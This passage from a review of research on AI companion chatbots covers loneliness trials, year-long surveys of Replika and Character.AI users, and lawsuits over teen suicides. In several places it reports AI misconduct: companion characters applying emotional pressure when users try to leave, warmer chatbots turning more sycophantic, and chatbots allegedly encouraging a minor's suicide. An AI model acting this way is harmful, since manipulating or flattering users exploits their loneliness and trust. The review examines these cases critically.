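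The UBC result fits poorly with the same account. The researchers used a GPT model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored far higher than the human partners on empathy and engagement. The size of Sam's lead is uncertain because a language model may give higher ratings to text written by another language model. But the ratings also showed that students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to each other, and that comparison is more reliable because humans wrote both sets of messages.

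Li's reciprocity explanation, that Sam's users had no chance to give support in return, is based on this difference. The evidence for it is only suggestive, because the experiment varied the partner and not the opportunity to give support. A fellow student also differs from Sam in other ways that could explain the result without reciprocity. Hepburn suggested that someone who is also homesick can simply answer "me too", and Li agreed that sharing the same situation matters. Li added that an acquaintance can bring a lonely person into a wider circle of friends.

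Researchers could test reciprocity by comparing two versions of the same chatbot, one of which has invented troubles and asks the user for advice. Companion makers already have a commercial reason to build that version. De Freitas (2026) describes an audit of five companion platforms whose characters all used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" De Freitas argues that simulated need makes it harder to stop because it draws on the user's instinct to look after others. If Li is right about what Sam lacked, the obvious way to supply it would also make the chatbot harder to leave.

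In *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, Osmonbekov (2026) asked Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, about a four-week French experiment in which people who talked to chatbots became lonelier. Epley replied that a chatbot does not give "that sense of being known by another person", and that no meaningful connection follows "because, in the end, there's nothing there". He was commenting on other researchers' data, and the experiment did not isolate being known as a cause. Epley's 2026 book, excerpted in WBUR's *A Little More Social* (2026), is about how talking to strangers, and talking about deeper things, makes people happier.

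Being known requires more than being heard. Sam remembered the barbecue, but in Epley's view, storing a note about a barbecue is not the same as knowing you. If so, users' beliefs about their partner should matter, and some evidence suggests they do. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 492 people spent 15 minutes exchanging increasingly personal questions and answers, and the AI created more closeness than humans did only when the researchers labelled it as human. Participants in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* did what its title describes.

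An earlier study from the UBC laboratory, by Folk, Yu and Dunn, points the other way. Folk and Dunn also worked on the two-week study. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. Their feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the partner was, not on whether they thought it was human. A warm reply may be enough in a single exchange, and the lack of a human partner may only start to matter over days.

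### Who the result applies to

De Freitas (2026) raises two objections to the UBC study. The first is that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions, but Li's account of Sam's memory answers this. The second, which is still valid, is that the human pairs met briefly in person before they started texting. That meeting may have created some trust that Sam had no way to build. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that pairs who meet only online might benefit less, so the 9% figure may not apply to a phone service that connects strangers.

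Petrova also reports that most of the students were not very lonely at the start. That left Sam little room to improve their scores, although the peers did improve them. People with severe or long-standing loneliness might respond differently to both Sam and the peers. The Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that people who were lonelier at the start did feel relief after using De Freitas and colleagues' chatbot, but this was measured straight after the conversation.

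GPT-4o mini is also far behind the models that companies sell in late 2026. A better model would write better messages and remember more, but that might not have changed the result. Sam already scored higher than the students on empathy, yet did less to reduce loneliness.

The study's most important limit for health care is that its participants were students, who are surrounded by possible friends. Dunn's suggestion that isolated older people might benefit more is reasonable, but the study has no data on them. For a housebound patient who would otherwise talk to nobody, the closest comparison is Sam against the journal, where the chatbot did no better on loneliness and somewhat better on negative mood. If a care service replaces a regular visitor with a chatbot, the closest comparison is Sam against the peer, where the chatbot did worse.

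Neither team measured what heavier use might displace in a person's life. Another two-week experiment suggests that such displacement can matter even when people do not use AI for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or a single day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), saw more people in person and asked others for help that they would otherwise have sought from the chatbot. The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Eight or ten messages a day to Sam probably displaced very little, so we can infer little from the UBC finding that chatbots did not make students lonelier about someone who spends three hours every evening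 on Replika.

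## Month-long trials of relationship-seeking chatbots

Every student who texted Sam got the same friendly chatbot, so Li and colleagues could not tell whether a warmer or cooler one would have worked better. Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, varied chatbots' warmth in two trials with 3,534 UK adults between April and June 2025. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to one once and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

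### How the researchers set the dose

Companies use written instructions to create a chatbot's character, but these are poorly suited to experiments because a user can get the chatbot to abandon them and nobody can say how much warmer "very friendly" is than "friendly". Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations directly.

As a language model reads a message, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, of the same length, that corresponds to a trait. Adding it to the activations makes the replies show more of the trait, and subtracting it makes them show less:

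steered activations = normal activations + λ × steering vector

To find a vector for relationship-seeking, the team had language models write thousands of test conversations with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. The team then trained the vector so that adding it at a middle layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, made the warm replies more probable and subtracting it made the cold replies more probable.

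The multiplier λ sets the dose of relationship-seeking behavior. At 0, the model behaves as Meta released it. At +1, it jokes and acts as if it wants a bond, while at −1 it is formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1) for the whole study.

Before the trials, 297 people rated the chatbot at different doses. Their warmth ratings rose linearly with λ, while their coherence ratings stayed about the same. The team also simulated users who demanded a change of style halfway through a conversation. The steered model's warmth score moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

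The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more agreement as well, and the trials cannot separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

### Four weeks of conversations

Participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships, and the rest to debates about UK policy. The researchers also randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

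After each conversation, people rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was on scales from 0 to 100. On Fridays they also rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", to measure separation distress. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% finished the month, and dropout rates did not differ noticeably between versions of the chatbot.

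The main analysis compares people who had a warm chatbot (a positive λ) with people who had a cold one (a negative λ).

| Rating, 0 to 100 | Warm minus cold, averaged over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 by the twentieth session |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, no clear difference | Steady |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with warm chatbots |
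| Sadness at the end of the week's conversations | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with warm chatbots |
| Mood just after an emotional conversation | +2.5 | Slipped with warm chatbots |

Memory made little difference to most of these ratings, although people noticed it. Even among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm chatbot rated its memory 13 points higher than those with a cold one.

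### Liking and wanting

The gap in engagingness between warm and cold chatbots shrank over the month. People tired of the warm ones, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and got used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19. Participants found emotional topics more engaging than policy debates at first, but over the whole month they rated them no more engaging and 4.3 points less helpful.

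As time passed, people liked the warm chatbots less but wanted them more. Kirk and colleagues had borrowed this warning sign from addiction research. Excitement also fades in human friendships, but good friends usually come to understand each other better, whereas people's sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

One statement about sadness is weak evidence of "wanting" as addiction researchers use the term. The average rating was below 50, so the typical participant did not feel very sad. Most of the rise also came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, and people are often sad when something ends. The difference between the groups is a more reliable finding than the rise. People with warm chatbots were sadder than those with cold ones, and the loss can't explain this because both groups lost their chatbots.

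The researchers also drew a trend line for each person's liking and another for their wanting, and sorted people by whether each line rose or fell. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more and missed it less. The remaining 23% liked it less but grew sadder to stop, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency formation. To measure how much warmth adds to this risk, they used a figure from epidemiology:

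number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

One extra person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot rather than a cold one. When the warm chatbot discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed policy, there was one extra person for every 11.

The pattern was common even where dependency seems unlikely. The published odds ratio implies that about 18% of people who debated UK policy with a cold chatbot had it, compared with about 27% of those who discussed their feelings with a warm one. The sorting uses only the direction of each line, not its steepness, so it counts slight drifts as well as strong attachment. The nine-point difference is evidence that companion-like use pushes more people in this direction. But the 23% is a poor guide to how many users become dependent, because nobody checked whether these people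 found it hard to stop or neglected other parts of their lives.

### Why a moderate dose appealed most

The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings with three terms for the dose:

rating = baseline + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

For engagingness, b₁ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative. At low doses the first term dominates, so a little warmth raises the rating. Going from 0.5 to 1 doubles the first term but quadruples the second and multiplies the third by eight, so the curve turns down. Of the doses tested, +0.5 scored highest for engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future.

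Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at +1 to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A chatbot that claims a childhood or gushes at every message may similarly put people off. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the drop, because people in the earlier test found the warmest versions coherent.

The team scored 100 models for relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 matched a dose of 0.28, slightly closer to the dose that produced the most attachment than to neutral. Companies commonly train models on people's preferences in single interactions. A warm chatbot's advantage is largest in the first conversation, so this training would select for more warmth than people still enjoy after a month.

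This result complicates rules against excessive relationship-seeking. A ban on chatbots declaring love or claiming to suffer would prohibit behaviour that many users already dislike, but could still allow the moderate warmth that people become most attached to.

### Health after four weeks

Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect of a warm chatbot, compared with a cold one, was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (−0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals exclude a small effect of 0.2. Loneliness answers count towards both scores, so a change in loneliness alone would be harder to detect.

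These numbers measure only the effect of a chatbot's warmth, because everyone in the month-long trial talked to an AI. If talking to any chatbot for a month made people healthier or sicker, the warm and cold groups would have changed equally and the difference between them would still be zero.

People who spent the month on emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether emotional talk did harm or just failed to help, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The emotional group ended about level with them and the policy group 0.09 standard deviations better, so the researchers suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered harm. This comparison was not randomised, and the published interval for the policy group, 0.08 to 0.25,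 cannot match an estimate of 0.09, because an interval of this kind is centred on the estimate.

### Goodbyes and beliefs about consciousness

At the end, the researchers told participants that they would shut down the servers, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after a single conversation.

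On average, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm chatbots than to cold ones, because people with the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often. Almost 16% of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Some participants were probably being polite or curious, so the goodbye rate is a rough measure of attachment.

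People who used warm chatbots became 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and discussing emotional topics added 7.5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

Warm chatbots also moved people 14.5 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average stayed on the tool side. People who used warm chatbots were more likely to say that AI systems in general seem conscious (by 11.0 points) and slightly more likely to say that AI systems really are conscious or have feelings (by 4.9 points). Most participants still did not believe this.

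The participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, so a label would have added no information. Their beliefs shifted anyway, which supports Agius's point about the limits of disclosure.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Kirk and colleagues compared versions of a research model. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared a commercial companion with a non-AI activity. They randomly assigned 183 people from Prolific to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof and earned a bonus for taking part on more days. The 155 who finished took part between six and seven days a week.

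Replika did not significantly change people's loneliness, which the researchers measured four times with the full 20-question UCLA scale, or their satisfaction with their social lives. With about 78 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.3 standard deviations, around six times as wide as Kirk and colleagues' margin for emotional health, so a modest benefit or harm could easily have gone undetected.

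After a week, Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise in the desire to connect with other people, which would help the makers' case. But the questions asked whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", without specifying a human, so wanting more Replika would also have raised the score.

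People who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that it affected their relationships more, mostly for the better. The researchers suggest that needing company leads people to humanise the chatbot, which in turn makes it matter more to their social lives. They did not assign people to humanise it, so this is a correlation, and the questionnaire on social health showed no matching improvement. The 31 Replika users the researchers classed as psychologically vulnerable reported no larger effects than the rest, but that group is too small to support firm conclusions.

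Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Only 6 of the 65 who replied were still using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that the companion would be no more habit-forming than the games, and it turned out to be less so. Wordle, which offers one puzzle a day, is a demanding comparison, but Replika's low figure matters even without that comparison. Kirk and colleagues' participants said they were more inclined to seek AI companionship, whereas most people in the Replika trial dropped their companion once the researchers stopped paying them. People's stated interest in AI companionship may therefore be a poor guide to whether they go on to use it.

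### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran the largest test of a mainstream product, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a format (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

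The randomised part of the study found no significant effect of voice or topic on any of the four outcomes. An early MIT Media Lab summary linked personal conversations to more loneliness and non-personal ones to more dependence. People may still quote those results, but the revised abstract no longer reports them as effects.

The widely reported finding was that people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended the month with worse scores, whichever group they were in. In news coverage quoted in MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm. The researchers assigned voice and topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so a quarrel with a partner, for example, could lead someone both to talk to ChatGPT more and to finish the month lonelier.

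The trial allows a rough check of whether longer use causes loneliness. People assigned to a voice chatbot chose to spend longer with it than people assigned to text. If the extra minutes caused much loneliness, the voice groups should have finished lonelier, but the groups did not differ significantly. The check is weak because a voice might also comfort people, which could cancel the harm.

According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across all nine groups during the month, and the links with heavy use were also small. Every group used the chatbot, so either change might reflect the time of year.

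### The case for and against companions after a month

These trials count against the makers' promise of better wellbeing. A warm chatbot improved mood for a while but had no detectable benefit for health, and Replika did no better than a crossword. The trials also count against a strong version of the humanist complaint. Whitton's second step was that companion apps are linked to worsening mental health, but over three or four weeks neither a warm chatbot nor Replika made the average participant's mental health worse.

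The critics' best evidence is that people become attached to the chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano summarise a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which people encouraged to use chatbots for emotional conversation became more attached to them, though not more dependent on them, than people who carried on as normal. They also describe a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis, whose 118 participants liked an older chatbot less with each meeting. Neither finding is surprising given Kirk and colleagues' results.

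Some descriptions go further than the data, such as a summary of a talk by Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), which refers to "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues point out two differences from addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually deepens dependence, but the highest level of warmth put people off. People with addictions also carry on despite harm, which the trial did not find. Kirk and colleagues think the risk may be better described as displacement of healthier activities. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found wide variation in people's involvement but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

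A defender of companion apps could point out that the word games brought no health benefit either and kept far more of their players than the chatbots did, yet hardly anyone wants to regulate Wordle. People are free to spend ten minutes a day on something just because they enjoy it. To answer this, critics have to argue that attachment to a simulated person crowds out real people or endangers a minority. The trials provide little evidence of crowding out. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Guingrich and Graziano found a loss of social health, though ten minutes a day takes little time away from other people. The best randomised evidence of displacement is still the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which people gave up AI assistants rather than companions.

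### From paid volunteers to patients

An average can hide a danger to a minority of users. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, and people pressed it only for technical problems. But when something happens to none of *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which for 1,996 participants is one in 665. The trial could therefore have missed a crisis that affects one user in a thousand each month, or a thousand people a month among a million users.

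The volunteers also differed from the patients Whitton worried about. They could take part in an online panel, pass attention checks and keep a daily appointment for weeks, so the sample will contain few people with dementia, psychosis or severe depression, and no one on a hospital ward. Weekly debriefs and continuous monitoring protected the volunteers, but a person who downloads an app at home gets neither.

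Paying people to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a day changes the behaviour under study, so researchers cannot see who would have talked for four hours. The participants also had not sought out a companion, and people who have can react more strongly. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when the company updates the character's personality. A few weeks of set conversations may not produce the bond behind that kind of grief, and detecting slower effects requires studies that last a year or more.

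The three trials compared warm chatbots with cold ones, Replika with Wordle, and voice with text. None of these comparisons matches a decision in care. A ward manager considering a companion app for a patient needs to know how it compares with a volunteer's visit or an afternoon with nothing planned.

One result is still a practical warning for hospitals. Sadness about the chatbot rose most in the final week, when people were about to lose it. A hospital that lends a patient a companion will normally take it back at discharge, when many patients are about to be alone again.

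## Year-long surveys of chatbot users

Three research teams have followed people for about a year, far longer than the trials lasted, by surveying them or reading their online posts. None could randomly assign people to use chatbots, so those who did may have been lonelier than others before they started.

### Four surveys in twelve months

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially over the previous four months and how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt in that time. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions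 as well as regular chats and companionship. Between 26% and 30% of people reported some social use in each survey.

Repeated surveys help to show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because researchers can take account of each person's earlier answers. In simplified form, the analysis has two parts:

isolation now = a × isolation four months ago + b × chatbot use four months ago

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use four months ago + d × isolation four months ago

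Suppose Priya and Tom both rate their isolation at 4 in January, but Priya talks to a chatbot far more often. In May, Priya's rating is 5 and Tom's is still 4. Many pairs like this would make b positive, as critics of companion apps expect. If lonely people turn to chatbots, d will be positive.

The comparison depends on how well the January rating captures a person's lasting tendency to feel lonely. A single answer is an imperfect measure of that tendency, and heavy chatbot use may be a further sign of it. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each answer with the same person's average over the year, which tests whether people feel lonelier than usual after using a chatbot more than usual.

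Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more, and that people who used chatbots more later felt more isolated. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says the researchers would expect such changes to be "relatively subtle".

When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected used chatbots more four months later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Dunn explains that connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so it changes slowly. That is plausible, but the evidence that chatbot use leads to isolation still depends on one question in an exploratory analysis, where chance patterns are more likely to turn up. Folk and Dunn urge caution for that reason. Their evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is stronger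 because the pattern appeared with both measures.

The surveys also covered major life events, such as moving home, breaking up or becoming a parent. After a breakup people felt less connected, but they did not use chatbots more, so breakups probably don't explain the pattern. Drop-out is a bigger concern, because only 979 people (46%) answered all four surveys, and someone who answered only one provides no information about change.

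### Character.AI users at a single point in time

Folk and Dunn surveyed the general public, while a team that included Stanford University researchers studied people who already used a companion product. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. They measured well-being by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, six statements about matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others.

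Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot. People's stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to how they use the app.

At the same overall level of use, people who named companionship as their main purpose scored 0.48 lower on well-being (−0.70 to −0.25). The coefficients are labelled as standardised, but the model's baseline of 4.57 suggests that this is about half a point on the seven-point scale. Heavier use went with higher well-being. This may be partly because the measure of heavy use includes pride in using chatbots, which contented people may be more willing to report.

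The gap was wider among companionship seekers who used the app intensively or told the chatbots a lot about themselves. Neither result was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated purpose.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship, and they had much lower well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) goes beyond this evidence in its headline, because a single survey cannot show that anything got worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that the link between companionship and low well-being was about equally strong whether people had many friends or few.

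For heavy use in general, the number of friends did matter. Leaving out the other factors, the estimate was

well-being = baseline + 0.25 × use + 0.51 × network − 0.11 × use × network

For someone whose network is one standard deviation smaller than average, each extra unit of use is associated with 0.36 higher well-being (0.25 + 0.11). For someone whose network is one standard deviation larger, the figure is 0.14. The researchers suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefits of friendship. But the same equation would fit if chatbots help people with few friends the most, and the survey does not show which explanation is right.

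Other surveys give different results. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* describes a large study of Japanese adults in which companion users reported higher well-being, and the link was strongest among the loneliest.

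### The Character.AI follow-up

In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about twelve months later to see how engagement develops. They measured engagement by how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. Of the 439, 108 had stopped using the app, and the researchers counted their later engagement as zero.

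People who were more engaged at the start tended to be more engaged a year later, and people who were more engaged at that point had lower well-being. The researchers tested whether spending less time with people in person could explain this. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, adjusted for well-being at the start.

| Engagement at follow-up | Link with time spent with people | Link with well-being through that time | Remaining link with well-being |
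|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Confiding in chatbots | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The third column multiplies the association between engagement and time with people by the association between time with people and well-being. More time with people was associated with higher well-being (0.14 to 0.15), and −0.17 × 0.14 is about −0.02. By this route, someone one standard deviation more engaged than average would move from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

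The researchers conclude that lower in-person contact mainly explains the link between engagement and well-being, but their results only weakly support "mainly". In-person contact accounts for less than a third of the total link, although the remainder was not statistically significant.

A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the follow-up survey, with one question about the past week. Displacement means that contact fell, which a single measurement can't show. The heaviest users may have seen few people all along.

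This part of the analysis also takes engagement and well-being from the same follow-up survey. To check whether this mattered, the researchers simulated engagement at points between the two surveys. The link with lower well-being never changed direction, but it weakened as they gave more weight to engagement a year earlier. A month in which someone feels low, sees few people and chats a lot would also produce this pattern.

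### Drop-out, self-report and reverse causation

Nearly two thirds of the original Character.AI sample did not return. Most of them had left Prolific, so the team could not contact them. At the start, the people who later returned were less happy and used the chatbots less intensively than those who did not. The tables show average life satisfaction of 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the first figure includes everyone and the second only those who returned, so the difference does not measure how much users' satisfaction changed.

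The researchers adjusted for how likely participants were to return, but acknowledge that this cannot remove bias from factors they did not measure. The follow-up makes engagement look worse than it is if the enthusiastic users who dropped out were doing well, and better than it is if they were doing badly.

Self-reports can also distort the links in either direction. Someone who feels gloomy on the day of the survey may rate their life poorly, underestimate how much company they had and overestimate their time on the app, which would create a link where none existed. Random mistakes in answers can hide real links.

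Even if chatbots had no effect on anyone, a job loss between the two surveys could produce the pattern that the displacement theory predicts. A user who no longer sees colleagues might feel miserable and spend their evenings talking to a character, then report high engagement, little company and low well-being at follow-up. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier wouldn't correct for this, because the job loss came later.

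Loneliness can have the same effect without any dramatic event, and Folk and Dunn's results suggest that lonely people choose chatbots. A chatbot could help somewhat while its users remained lonelier than non-users, much as people who take painkillers are in more pain than people who don't.

### Replika users' posts on Reddit

Posts written for other reasons avoid some of these problems, because people don't have to remember how they felt. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the Reddit posts of people who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and compared the year before each person's first post in a Replika forum with the year after. The three comparison groups came from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and general forums about films and cute animals.

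The researchers first matched Replika users with people who had posted similarly in the earlier year, including how often their posts showed signs of loneliness or depression. This left 1,984 Replika users. They then calculated

effect = (change among Replika users) − (change among comparison users)

This removes the effects of stable differences between the groups and of events that affect everyone equally. Software trained on forums about loneliness and mental health classified the posts. Relative to the comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that it classified as lonely rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, and the share it classified as expressing suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with others, which the researchers count as a benefit.

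Lonely language may hardly have risen among Replika users, so these results may support the critics less than they seem to. The average difference reported for that group is 0.03, against −0.30 to −0.47 for the comparison groups. If these figures are changes from one year to the next, most of the effect comes from a fall in lonely language among people who did not use Replika. Matching could cause such a fall. To find film fans who wrote as many lonely posts as Replika users, the researchers would tend to select people who were having an unusually bad year, and many of them would have recovered anyway.

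The choice of starting date causes another problem. The researchers collected everything people posted, and by definition nobody had posted in a Replika forum before their starting date. Users often discuss loneliness there, sometimes as their reason for trying the app, so someone could write more posts about loneliness after joining without feeling any lonelier.

The researchers also interviewed 18 companion users. One had rehearsed a conversation with a character before talking to a friend. Another no longer saw the need for a social circle and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The interviews cannot establish how common either experience is, but they do show that some users replace human company with a chatbot and that others benefit from rehearsing conversations with one.

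### Experiments on displacement

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, which makes their experiment better evidence of displacement than any of the surveys. A browser extension that blocked 36 AI services helped enforce the rules.

Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. If each minute with a chatbot simply replaced a minute with a friend, the opposite should be true. The researchers suggest that AI replaces small exchanges, such as asking a relative for a recipe. Only 7.7% of participants' written answers described turning to people for help they would have sought from AI, while 42.3% reported little or no change in their social lives.

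Participants dropped out of this experiment too. About 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though other methods of handling the missing answers gave similar results. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, which may have influenced their answers. Only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the experiment provides little evidence about replacing a friend with an AI companion.

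Chatbots can also encourage people to talk to each other. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn in which people who used an AI to prepare for a difficult conversation were more likely to have it than people who used AI for something unrelated.

### When a tiny average effect matters

An effect of 0.02 standard deviations could matter to a health service, depending on how many people use chatbots and how the harm is spread among them.

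Suppose 10 million people use chatbots for company, and the chatbots increase their loneliness by 0.02 standard deviations on average. Suppose also that loneliness scores follow a bell curve and that doctors would worry about the loneliest 10%, or a million of these users. There are two very different ways to get the same average:

- **Widespread harm:** Everyone becomes 0.02 standard deviations lonelier. The share above the doctors' threshold rises from 10% to about 10.35%, or 35,000 more people.
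- **Concentrated harm:** For 98% of users nothing changes, while the other 2% (200,000 people) become a full standard deviation lonelier. In that group the share above the threshold rises from 10% to about 39%, or 58,000 more people.

*AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a review of 70 studies in which loneliness, isolation and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death. If one in 200 of the newly lonely people would normally die each year, and loneliness raised that rate by 26%, there would be about 45 extra deaths a year from the widespread harm and 75 from the concentrated harm. It is doubtful that loneliness causes a 26% increase, because illness also makes people lonely.

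The surveys cannot distinguish these cases. In a sample the size of the Character.AI follow-up, 2% is about nine people, and normal variation among the other 430 would hide their decline. Even a randomised trial would need roughly 39,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of 0.02.

A better study would follow a very large number of people from before they first used a companion, along with a comparison group. It would report the average change and how many people in each group got much worse, since lawsuits against Character.AI allege severe harm to particular users. It would measure time with other people at every survey. It would also need usage records from the companies, which could show whether large declines cluster among people who chat for hours a day or were already unwell.

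## Deaths, complaints and fines involving companion apps

Year-long surveys can miss a severe harm that affects few users, so the evidence for it comes from lawsuits, clinicians, regulators and people who test the apps. Whitton told MEPs that companion apps had repeatedly been linked to worsening mental health and suicide attempts. That is correct if "linked" means that people have reported such cases many times, but the best-known lawsuits ended before a court could decide whether the apps caused the harm.

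### The Character.AI lawsuits

Megan Garcia filed the first of these lawsuits in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had sexualised conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a television character, and that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). She also sued Character.AI's two founders and Google. Both founders had worked at Google, which hired them back in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to some of Character.AI's technology (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026).

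Families in Colorado, Texas and New York also sued. BEUC and Sciences Po's law clinic found that several complaints alleged sexual content involving minors, characters that turned children against friends and family, and features designed to create dependence.

Garcia argued that the app was a defective product. Under strict liability, a maker that was not careless can still owe compensation for harm from a defective product, but the plaintiff has to show that the defect caused the harm. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST, opposes this approach. He argues that courts know too little to weigh all the consequences and could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm.

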